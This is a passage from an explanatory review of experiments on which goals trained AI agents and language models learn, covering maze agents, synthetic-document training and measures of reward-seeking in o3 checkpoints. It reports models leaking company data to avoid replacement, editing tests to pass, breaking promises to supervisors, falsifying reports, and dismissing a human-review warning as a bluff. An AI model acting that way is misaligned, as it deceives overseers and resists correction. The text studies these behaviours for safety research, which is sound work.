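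A positive interaction does not necessarily mean that the cheese training strengthened a model's pro-American leaning. After reading the pro-American documents, OLMo gave fewer pro-American answers with the cheese training than without it, so the training did not strengthen its leaning. Its interaction can be positive only if the cheese training lowered the score even more in the model that had read no documents. At most, then, the documents reduced the drop caused by the cheese training.

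The measure can also miss a real effect. If the documents alone bring a model close to the maximum score, the cheese training can't raise it much further. Baines and colleagues also trained each version with a single seed, so their intervals leave out the variation between training runs. Their results still make it hard to treat the original experiment as a general demonstration that documents resolve ambiguity, because the documents often taught the value by themselves, and how much the cheese training added depended on the model and the value.

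### Profit or the charter

Baines and colleagues' main experiment includes a proper conflict test. In an invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns trading voyages to crews and might follow either of two rules. Under the "Coin" rule, it picks the crew with the lowest quote, which maximizes profit because the payment for each voyage is fixed. Under the "Charter" rule, it first excludes crews that lack the required skill or specialty or have already made three voyages that week. It then picks the remaining crew with the fewest voyages that year, using further tie-breakers if needed.

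The Charter does not mention price, so a script can change the quoted prices until the two rules pick the same crew, or different crews, without affecting what the Charter requires. The match between the rules in each training example is therefore exact and easy to check, much like the pairing of colour and shape in Brown and Young's mazes.

The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion parameters. One copy trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Each set contained about 47.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), and each copy trained on its set four times, alongside an equal amount of ordinary text. After general training in following instructions, both copies trained on the same 8,192 assignments, on which the two rules always agreed. In the conflict tests, the copy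 trained on the Charter documents chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time, and the copy trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Two smaller Gemma models behaved similarly, but one with 4 billion parameters was unaffected by the documents at every dose the researchers tried.

Half of the documents contained worked examples of a dispatcher applying the rule, so they demonstrated the behaviour as well as explaining it. A related test shows that the examples mattered. Two of the Charter's seven clauses for choosing a crew never decided an assignment in fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned GLM on assignments that always followed the Charter, its adherence to these two clauses was 53% if it had read the documents and 19% if it had not. The gain shrank when they replaced the worked examples of those clauses with descriptions of the same length.

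The training method also mattered in a comparison using a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters. When the model learned from example answers, the Charter documents raised its rate of following the Charter by 34%. When it learned by reinforcement on the same tied assignments, without writing out any reasoning first, the difference was only 8%, and it mostly chose the cheapest crew whatever it had read. Both rules earned the same reward throughout, so the learning algorithm evidently helped determine which rule the model followed.

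### How much contrary evidence it takes

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 tied assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the rule the model had not read about. After this change, the Charter copy chose the Charter's crew 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the Coin copy chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

As few as 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens of reading, but these examples also remove the ambiguity. For the Charter copy, "choose the cheapest crew" now fits every fine-tuning example, while the Charter fits only 98% of them. A model that learns well from its data should switch to the rule that fits them all. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels had a similarly large effect, which nobody considered a defect in the agent.

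The result from a second mixture is harder to interpret. In this mixture, 80% of the assignments were tied, 10% favoured the Charter and 10% favoured profit. Most of the documents' influence disappeared, which may seem surprising because the data as a whole favoured neither rule. But this too could be ordinary learning, since a model that fitted these data closely would follow each rule about half the time when they conflicted. The loss of influence matters in practice because real fine-tuning data contain mistakes, and a small share of consistent mistakes could undo what the documents were meant to establish.

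The documents did give more protection in a more realistic setting. Li and colleagues tested models as email agents that discover they may soon be replaced and can prevent it by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations. Fine-tuning combined with documents explaining how a model should regard its own replacement reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on answers with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

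Baines and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2.5 and replaced 2% of the fine-tuning answers with opposite ones. The rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% in the model trained on the documents, while the rate in a model not trained on them was 65%. With 20% opposite answers, the first model's rate reached 67%, the same as before any of this training but still lower than the second model's.

**What a model states and what it chooses.** The two versions of the Charter model, with and without the 164 contrary examples, were nearly indistinguishable in conversation. They recited the Charter and said they preferred rules to profit at similar rates, although one usually followed the Charter and the other usually didn't. Google DeepMind saw a milder mismatch when it trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desirable traits. Early versions could list the traits better than before but did not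 reliably show them in conversation. That work involved no competing values, but it also supports the view that researchers have to give a model choices to learn which goal it prefers, because its description of its own values may not match them.

### Favourite teams without an explanation

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) varied the training examples and gave no explanation for them, whereas the cheese experiment gave two explanations for one set of examples. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 98 short exchanges naming a favourite team from a coastal US state, and another on 99 naming teams from the American South. Each set fits both a narrow interest in certain teams and the outlook of a person from that region. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative.

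Terry asked the original model and both fine-tuned models nine political questions that he had registered in advance, each answered with a number from 0 to 9. The fine-tuned models' answers moved away from the original's in much the same way. Both models became more favourable to the right to bear arms and to abortion, and both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original almost always answered 9. When he asked them to explain their more extreme answers, many of the explanations were incoherent or contradicted the number.

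Terry suggests that the models may mainly have learned to state opinions, since the original usually declines to. Fine-tuning a third copy on favourite colours would test this. If its political answers shifted in the same way, the teams had little effect on the first two copies' answers. The result is also a reason for caution about the cheese transcripts, because a model may not pick up an association that seems obvious to the researcher, such as Southern teams with conservative politics, when nothing points to it.

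### Changing what a model believes is rewarded

The goal of doing whatever the grader rewards fits almost any training. The *grader* is the program or model that scores answers in training. As long as it rewards what users and developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to help. The training of Friedl and colleagues' agent also fits two goals, since the agent might learn to give either the true label or the label an engineer would give. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the tendency to please the grader *reward-seeking*, and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

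Researchers separated the goals in CoinRun by moving the coin, but here they have to change what the model believes its grader wants. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader wants is unreliable, because the model may not believe it or may take it for a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore instill the belief by training the model on synthetic documents that treat it as true.

The simplest example uses two ways of building a list in Python. A *list comprehension* does it in a single expression, while a *for-loop* adds the items one at a time. Both produce the same list, so the choice is a matter of style. Suppose a model learns that graders reward comprehensions and starts to use more of them. It might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like comprehensions too.

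Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem, which they call *belief transfer*, in early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After it was given documents in which European law favoured comprehensions, the model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and it started using comprehensions.

The solution is to teach two opposing facts at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

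gap = comprehension rate in the first copy − comprehension rate in the second

The table gives some invented results.

| The model's tendency | First copy | Second copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 20% | +70 points |
| Follows users | 20% | 90% | −70 points |
| Likes comprehensions regardless | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Subtracting removes any preference the model already had for one style, but not a general tendency to believe documents about one party more than documents about the other. Højmark and colleagues therefore matched the two sets of documents in length, tone and variety.

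A difference in percentages can understate an effect when a rate is already near 0% or 100%, so the researchers compute their averages in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, as in the Boltzmann model of choice. An increase of one unit raises a rate from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%.

They repeated the procedure with two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They also used four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens, half for each of its two authorities. The documents described only what the authorities preferred and never a model acting on those preferences, because the model might otherwise imitate the behaviour.

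### Checking the measure on known cases

To test whether the gap identifies the right authority, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they collected runs in which the model followed an instruction to act for the chosen authority. They then removed the instruction, rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing this authority appeared to be the model's own aim, and fine-tuned the model on the edited runs.

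On short Python tasks, every version favoured the authority it was trained to please. In the test with comprehensions and loops, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

The researchers attribute this to the original gpt-oss-120b already leaning that way and to this version learning least well from its training. Compared with the original, it had moved towards users, as it should have. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the sign of a gap doesn't reliably show what a model learned from its latest training, and the change from an earlier version is better evidence.

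A second check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to pass by editing the tests. The training raised the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b developed a stronger tendency to cheat.

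These models' training was not ambiguous. It contained many distinguishing episodes, in which editing the tests earned reward from the grader but was not what a user would want. The check shows that the measure responds to such training, but it does not test which goal a model learns when the grader and the user always agree.

### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and each of its three rivals grew in the grader's favour from the early snapshots to the late one. The gaps between the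 other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

The growth might occur only because later snapshots absorb or recall the documents better. The flat gaps between the other authorities seem to be only weak evidence against this, because a model that doesn't care whether it follows users or a European law will have a gap near zero however well it remembers their preferences. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations separately, and concluded that none accounts for the growth.

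They also tested a choice that matters more than style, between honesty and finishing a task. The documents now described either a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then can finish the task only by using it.

| Snapshot | Breaks the promise when the grader is said to reward task completion | Breaks it when the grader is said to reward honesty | Gap in log-odds |
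|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second test, in which the model can avoid trouble by falsifying a report, gave a similar pattern. The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards completion. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. A plausible explanation is that it had already been acting as though completion was what counted.

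The reason for this tendency is less clear, though the gap is the same whatever the reason. OpenAI did not design this training to be ambiguous, and the reward may sometimes have favoured a shortcut over what users wanted. If so, the late snapshot learned what the reward favoured, and the result is not goal misgeneralization. If the grader always rewarded what the developers wanted, the tendency came from something else in the training.

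### The same tool with opposite assumptions

In the cheese experiment, Li and colleagues train a model on data that fits two values equally well and test what determines which one it learns. In the grader experiment, Højmark and colleagues start with a model whose training history is unknown and may fit several goals equally well. They test which goal it acts on when those goals call for different behavior. Both experiments use synthetic documents, but Li and colleagues need them to change the model's values, while Højmark and colleagues need them to change only its beliefs about others.

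Each result therefore gives a reason to doubt the other. Baines and colleagues found that, in several models, documents could teach a liking for American culture without any cheese data, so documents about a grader might teach a liking for graders. The known cases offer some reassurance, because the same documents produced different gaps in models with different training, so the documents alone can't have determined the outcome. Højmark and colleagues also kept descriptions of AI behaviour out of their documents, but they acknowledge that they did not compare the models before and after on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

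Another objection is that the authorities in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the work, are fictionalized versions of parties that the model probably already represents. It is easier to believe that an automatic grader rewards a coding style than that a company's executives have strong views on quotation marks, so a model might follow the grader partly because the documents about it are more credible. Kimi K2.5, which OpenAI did not make, has even less reason to follow OpenAI's leadership. The researchers reply that such biases affect every snapshot or version of a model equally, so they can distort the size of a gap but not how it changes from one snapshot or version to another. This holds unless further training also makes a model better at judging what is credible.

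The o3 snapshots had no safety training, so the result applies only to them. Training a model to follow its developers' wishes might well have reduced the gap before release. It would not necessarily have removed the gap, since gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI did release, tended to favour the grader before any extra training. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because models often failed to recall the documents in more complicated tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, and on a new model they could not tell whether the model truly did not seek reward or they had failed to plant the belief.

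Combining the designs would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers could give two copies of a base model documents that explain good code differently, one by what users need and the other by what scores well. Both copies would then train on identical coding tasks in which the grader and the user always agree. Two more copies would skip the coding tasks, as in the interaction test. Researchers could then use opposite beliefs about for-loops to test whether the explanation had determined whom each model follows, knowing that the reward had not.

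## What such experiments cannot show about an agent's goal

### Goals the test leaves out

A coding test in which the user's request conflicts with what the grader rewards can show which of the two a model follows more often, but a third goal might explain the result just as well. For example, the model might follow whoever it thinks knows more about code, whether user or grader, and have no particular interest in grading. Every conflict test has this weakness, because it distinguishes only between the goals that researchers thought to compare.

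The earlier nine-step path shows how much a missing candidate can matter. With only the gem and the line as candidates, the odds were 27 to 1 in favour of the gem, a probability of about 96%. If we add a third goal, "go to whatever is bright in the green channel", which predicts every step as well as the gem does, the odds become 27 to 27 to 1 and the probability of the gem falls to 49%. More episodes of the same kind would not help separate the gem from the green-channel goal, since both would predict them equally well.

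CoinRun researchers have gone further than most in separating rival goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that heading for a tall wall that faces left would explain much of what their agent did. Armstrong and colleagues show a similar agent jumping against the right-hand wall while a coin is visible behind the agent, which fits both "move right" and "go to the wall". Only a test with a permeable wall separated the two goals. The agent went straight through the wall, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall".

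Other goals remain possible. The agent starts every level at the left, so it would make the same moves, even beyond the wall, whether its goal was to move right or to get as far as possible from the start. Starting the agent at the right-hand end would distinguish these two goals, but Langosco and colleagues do not report such a test.

| Candidate goal | Solid end wall | Permeable end wall | Start at the right-hand end, solid wall |
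|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | presses against the wall | goes through | presses against the wall |
| Go to the end wall | stays at the wall | stops there or comes back | stays at the wall |
| Get far from the start | stays at the wall | goes through | runs left |

The best available remedy is to list the rival goals before the test and, for each pair, build a situation in which the two goals would lead to different behavior. One situation can work for several pairs, as the table shows. The list may still be incomplete, so it is safer to report that the agent goes right, even through an end wall, than that going right is its goal.

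### The same choice from different beliefs

An agent that runs past a coin might still have the goal of collecting coins. An agent's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its goal, meaning whatever it has learned about the world and the effects of its actions. Langosco and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent trained to pursue a coin in one place does not recognize it in another.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer of an agent's behaviour in training can predict about its choices after something in the environment changes, even when the agent's goal is known. They assume that the agent acts as though it had an internal model of causes and effects, that this model correctly predicts what each decision does in the training environment, and that the agent always takes the decision that is best according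 to the model.

In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B, to give as many patients as possible a good outcome. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a particular level. A works for half of these patients and B for all of them. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third. Overall, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the system chooses B.

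Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug, which brings blood pressure to that level. Nothing changes for the 40% of patients who were already there, so A still helps half of them (20% of all patients) and B helps all of them (40%). But the system has never encountered the other 60% at this level, and its model might predict that a treatment will now work for all of them or for none. A could therefore help from 20% to 80% of all patients, and B from 40% to 100%.

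| Situation | Success of A | Success of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, under either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Second drug, under one possible model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second drug, under another possible model | 80% | 40% | A |

Both models fit everything the system did in training, and both lead it to pursue the same goal. An observer who saw it choose A after the change might wrongly conclude that it had a different goal from a system that chose B.

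Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. In this simple case, let p be the share of patients already at the new level, and let a and b be the success rates of A and B among them. The observer can be sure that the system won't choose A only if

p × b > p × a + (1 − p)

The left side is the least that B could achieve, and the right side is the most that A could. Since b − a cannot exceed 1, the condition can hold only if p is more than one half. In the example, 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. In ambiguous training, the situations in the conflict test hardly ever occur, so p is near zero and the observer can rule out almost nothing from past behaviour.

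Prediction is even harder when the goal is unknown. Suppose the system pursues its own measure of health, and the observer knows only that this measure is good in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure is good. Under the official measure, the system's estimate of B's advantage over A could be as low as −0.4. Under its own measure, the estimate could be as low as −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the measures are related, the lower bound is −1, which rules out no possible value.

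Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds become tighter when an observer has also seen the agent in environments where experimenters changed some of the relevant variables. But if the observer knows only that some variable will behave differently, but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision.

These are worst-case results, like Friedl and colleagues' Lemma 1 about what training might produce. They allow any internal model, however odd, that fits the data, whereas real networks learn some things much more easily than others. Brown and Young's model could predict most of their maze agents' preferences because it included assumptions about how the agents learn. The theorems show that researchers need such assumptions and cannot replace them by watching the agent in training.

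### What a choice conceals

A conflict test shows which tendency prevailed on that occasion, but the agent may have learned the other one too. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes how psychologists have studied this problem in rats with a cross-shaped maze. The rat always starts from the north arm and always finds food in the west arm. It can succeed by learning either to go to that place or to turn right. To find out which it learned, researchers start it from the south arm. If the rat goes to the same place, it now turns left, and if it repeats the right turn, it ends up in the east arm.

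Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, trained rats on a maze of this kind for 14 days, with four trials a day. They tested each rat once on day 8 and once on day 16. Three minutes before each test, they injected one of two brain regions with either salt water or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily stops nerve cells from firing.

| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
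|---|---|---|
| Salt water | went to the place | repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | no preference | repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | went to the place | went to the place |

Further training changed which memory controlled the rats' behaviour without erasing their earlier memory of the place. On day 16, rats injected with salt water turned right, but rats with the same training went to the place when their caudate nucleus was silenced. Anyone who saw only the rats injected with salt water would conclude that they had learned to turn right.

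In a later study, *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum*, 12 rats divided equally between the two strategies on day 8 and again on day 16, yet eight of them had switched. If each rat chose at random, with a 50% chance of switching, there would be about a 19% chance that at least eight would switch. A single trial therefore can't distinguish a rat that has changed its strategy from one that never settled on any. This distinction is easier to test in maze agents, because researchers can run the same frozen network thousands of times.

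Two parts of a single network can also learn different proxies. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent has a policy, which chooses the actions, and a *value estimate*, which predicts how much reward is still to come. During training, the policy learns to favour actions that lead to more reward than the value estimate predicted. We might expect the two to learn the same proxy, because they share most of their network.

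To find out what raised the value estimate, the researchers compared it across 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also mapped which pixels influenced the estimate most. These maps always highlighted the end wall and sometimes the coin, so they did not settle whether the coin mattered a little. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite earlier work showing that such maps are not enough to explain an agent's behaviour, and that researchers should change the scene and see what happens, as the researchers did here by adding and removing the coin.

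With the permeable wall, the policy and the value estimate disagreed. In a typical episode, the value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been in training. The agent kept going right, although it would have stopped there or come back if the policy had been following the estimate. The policy had learned "move right", while the value estimate had learned something closer to "be next to the wall".

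Only the policy chooses actions, so it is reasonable to describe the agent's behaviour in terms of the policy's proxy. The value estimate would matter again if training resumed, because it would help determine which actions to reinforce. In agents that choose actions directly from value estimates, such as the Coup players, a mistaken estimate would affect behaviour immediately.

Researchers can look for a concealed tendency by testing the agent at several points in training, as Packard and McGaugh did with rats. They can also remove the favoured object and see whether the agent competently pursues the other one. Finally, they can switch off parts of the network, which is much easier than switching off parts of a rat's brain because a computer can restore the network exactly afterwards.

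### Goals and routines

"Turn right" might be a poor description of a goal, even for a rat that always turns right. The rat may turn right whenever it reaches the junction, whatever lies at the end of the arm. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested for this with *outcome devaluation*. They pair the food with an injection that makes the animal ill, then return the animal to the task. They call the behaviour a habit if the animal carries on as before, and goal-directed if it stops.

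Goodman reports that rats that have learned a turn tend to keep making it after the food is devalued, while rats that have learned a place tend to stop going there. The difference isn't always this clear. In one experiment, mice with long training kept looking for the devalued food but relied less on their usual turn when they started from the opposite arm. After the same training, their behavior could look more or less habitual depending on where the test began.

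Researchers could attempt something similar with a trained maze network. They could train a yellow-line agent briefly in an empty room where touching a yellow gem reduces its reward, then return it to the full maze. If it still went to the gem, its route probably didn't depend on the gem's value. A control group would need the same amount of extra training with an unrelated object, because any further training might disturb the agent's route.

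A more direct approach is to intervene in the network itself, as researchers did in 2026 with an agent trained on Heist, the game that Langosco and colleagues adapted for Keys and Chests. The agent collects up to three keys, opens the locks of the same colours, and reaches a gem. In training, the keys always came in the order blue, green, red. The researchers then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different object in each arm. It could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

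The result fits two explanations equally well. The agent may strongly prefer blue keys, which is how the result would be scored in a conflict test, or it may have learned a routine that begins with the blue key, even though the key had no use in this maze.

The researchers changed every *activation* (a unit's output) in one layer of the network by the same amount. When they added 4.8, the agent took the green key first 94% of the time. When they subtracted 5.8, it took the red key first 52% of the time. In both cases it could still find its way through the maze.

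They found a likely reason by tracking the activations through ordinary episodes. The activations began well below zero and jumped each time the agent collected something. In one part of the layer, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 by the end. Adding a constant therefore makes the beginning of an episode resemble a later stage, when the blue key has gone and the green key comes next. This supports the idea of a routine. The red key result fits less well, because lowering the activations should not make the network act as if it were near the end of the sequence, and the researchers could not fully explain it.

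In another intervention, the researchers zeroed the activations in the parts of the layer corresponding to three of the four arms. The agent then went to the remaining arm every time. It still avoided the other three arms when the researchers moved the objects, so the intervention seems to have changed which places the network marked as destinations, not how much it favoured a particular key.

These interventions prove that the activations affect where the agent goes. They also show that its ability to navigate doesn't depend on its usual choice of target, since it used the same skill to reach a different key. They don't prove that the network normally chooses its target the way it does during an intervention. A large change to the activations can put the network in a state it would never reach by itself, and the agent's response may come from a mechanism that plays no part in its normal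 behaviour. Setting activations to zero gives stronger evidence because zero is within their normal range. Nearly all the results come from one snapshot of one small network. Steering the agent to green keys also doesn't show that it already had a goal of collecting them.

Neither a choice nor an intervention of this kind shows that the network plans. Langosco and colleagues state that their results are not evidence of *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained model runs an internal search for ways to achieve some objective. An agent can go competently to the wrong place without such a search.

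### When a model can guess what the test is for

Participants in psychology experiments often work out what the researchers hope to find, and some change their behaviour to match. Psychologists call the cues that make this possible *demand characteristics*. An experiment with strong demand characteristics may mostly measure what participants believe about the experiment.

Language models may have the same problem, because they have read about how developers train and test them. A model that recognizes a safety test can reason about which answer would score well, and that answer may differ from what it would do otherwise. Reinforcement learning can unintentionally strengthen this habit, since a good guess about the grading sometimes leads to a higher reward. On this account, the model only needs to know about evaluations and to have earned more reward when it reasoned about them, so it could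 behave this way without a hidden goal or even the goal of getting reward.

There is some evidence of such a change. In one training run meant only to improve a model's capabilities, the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 2.0% of test transcripts at an early snapshot and 20.6% at a late one.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple conflict test for snapshots of OpenAI's o3 and for the released model. The prompt gives the model an instruction and a hint that answering with an odd number instead will earn reward. The test measures how often the model follows the hint. The prompt has no story about a company or a user, so the model has no reason to consider whether the situation is real.

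The late snapshot followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3, regardless of how the researchers worded the instructions. They then varied the test to rule out simpler explanations. Over the course of training, the model increasingly followed the hint when the reward field was named "score" or "grade", but it did not follow the hint when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss". The name should not have mattered if the model merely followed any conspicuous hint. The late snapshot also followed a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, after decoding it entirely in its reasoning.

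Confusion about what the researchers wanted can't fully explain the behavior either. The late snapshot sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt stated emphatically that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. It also sometimes did so when the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning if it broke the instructions. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

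This last result illustrates why Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into their models instead of stating them in a prompt.

The late snapshot's goal is also unclear. It might seek reward for its own sake or as a means to some longer-term goal, such as getting through training unchanged. In a discussion of the results, one participant argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such an obvious trick because the trick would give it away. Another replied that the model might correctly expect no serious consequences. The main conclusion about the model's motive in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* is "we can't tell what it is".

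That seems right, since each explanation predicts that the model will follow the hint. They might predict different behavior in tasks with nothing to suggest an evaluation. If the model's reasoning about grading is a response to cues, it should be less common in these tasks, whereas a model with a settled goal of getting reward should keep looking for ways to get it. Such tasks are hard to build, and get harder to build as models get better at noticing cues.

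The released o3's lower rate is ambiguous for a similar reason. Safety training may have weakened the tendency, or it may have taught the model to recognize this sort of trap. When the released model ignored the hint, its reasoning often included long discussions of alignment tests, which suggests that recognition explains at least part of the lower rate.

Maze agents don't have this problem. The CoinRun and yellow-line agents receive one small picture at a time and have no memory of earlier ones. They were not trained on text, and they were never rewarded for distinguishing a test from an ordinary level. An agent may react to a red line because it is unfamiliar, but it cannot work out that a researcher put the line there or what the researcher hopes to see. Its choice is therefore not an attempt to give the expected answer, though it may still be hard to interpret for all the other reasons.

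### What carries over from small agents

The argument for toy experiments is that researchers can control and repeat them. In a maze, they know exactly what earns reward and which cues are present, and they can change one thing and train the agent again. Training Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 512 white-line agents, at about 40 GPU minutes each, would take roughly 340 GPU hours, about as much as 11 of Langosco and colleagues' original training runs.

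Researchers who trained many agents discovered that much of an apparent preference for colour came from the way images store colour. They could not have learned this from a single agent. The developer of a large language model usually has only one finished version to study. If one training run in 500 produced an unusual goal, the developer could not estimate that rate from one model.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that frontier models, the most capable ones available, might also have rare tendencies that depend on the random seed. Their experiments make this worth checking but are not evidence that it happens.

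The case against relying on toy experiments is that their agents differ greatly from language models. Most maze agents start from random weights and learn one task, while a language model begins its final training with a wide range of concepts and habits. Researchers can recolour or move the objects that serve as goals in a maze, but they have no similarly simple way to manipulate honesty or helpfulness. Instructions can also resolve an ambiguity for a language model, and the model can guess that it is being tested.

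Results do not always carry over from one small game to another. Shah and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin at random positions in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agents then collected coins placed anywhere. But in the corner maze, a modest spread of cheese positions was not enough for similar success. So there is little reason to expect a threshold from either game to hold for a chatbot.

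The history of the rat experiments suggests a better use for such findings. Goodman recounts that psychologists argued for much of the 1940s and 1950s about whether rats naturally learn places or turns. The results depended on the conditions, with rats tending to learn places in rooms with plenty to see, and turns in bare rooms, under stress or after long training. The psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats are by nature neither place learners nor turn learners, and that further experiments to settle the question would be fruitless.

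Whether neural networks prefer colour or shape may be a question of the same kind. The answer has already changed with the size of the objects, the background, the type of network and the agent's earlier training. The finding that these factors can change a choice is more likely to carry over to larger models, and each factor suggests an experiment on them.

Researchers could start by testing whether Brown and Young's finding in mazes, that an established preference can inhibit a new one, also holds in language models. They could fine-tune one copy of a model on examples that fit affordability but not pro-American values, then train it and an untouched copy on the ambiguous cheese transcripts. If the finding holds, the transcripts should increase pro-American answers less in the first copy than in the second. Repeating the comparison with several seeds, and with the two values swapped, would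 show whether the effect depends on the order of training or on something specific to affordability.
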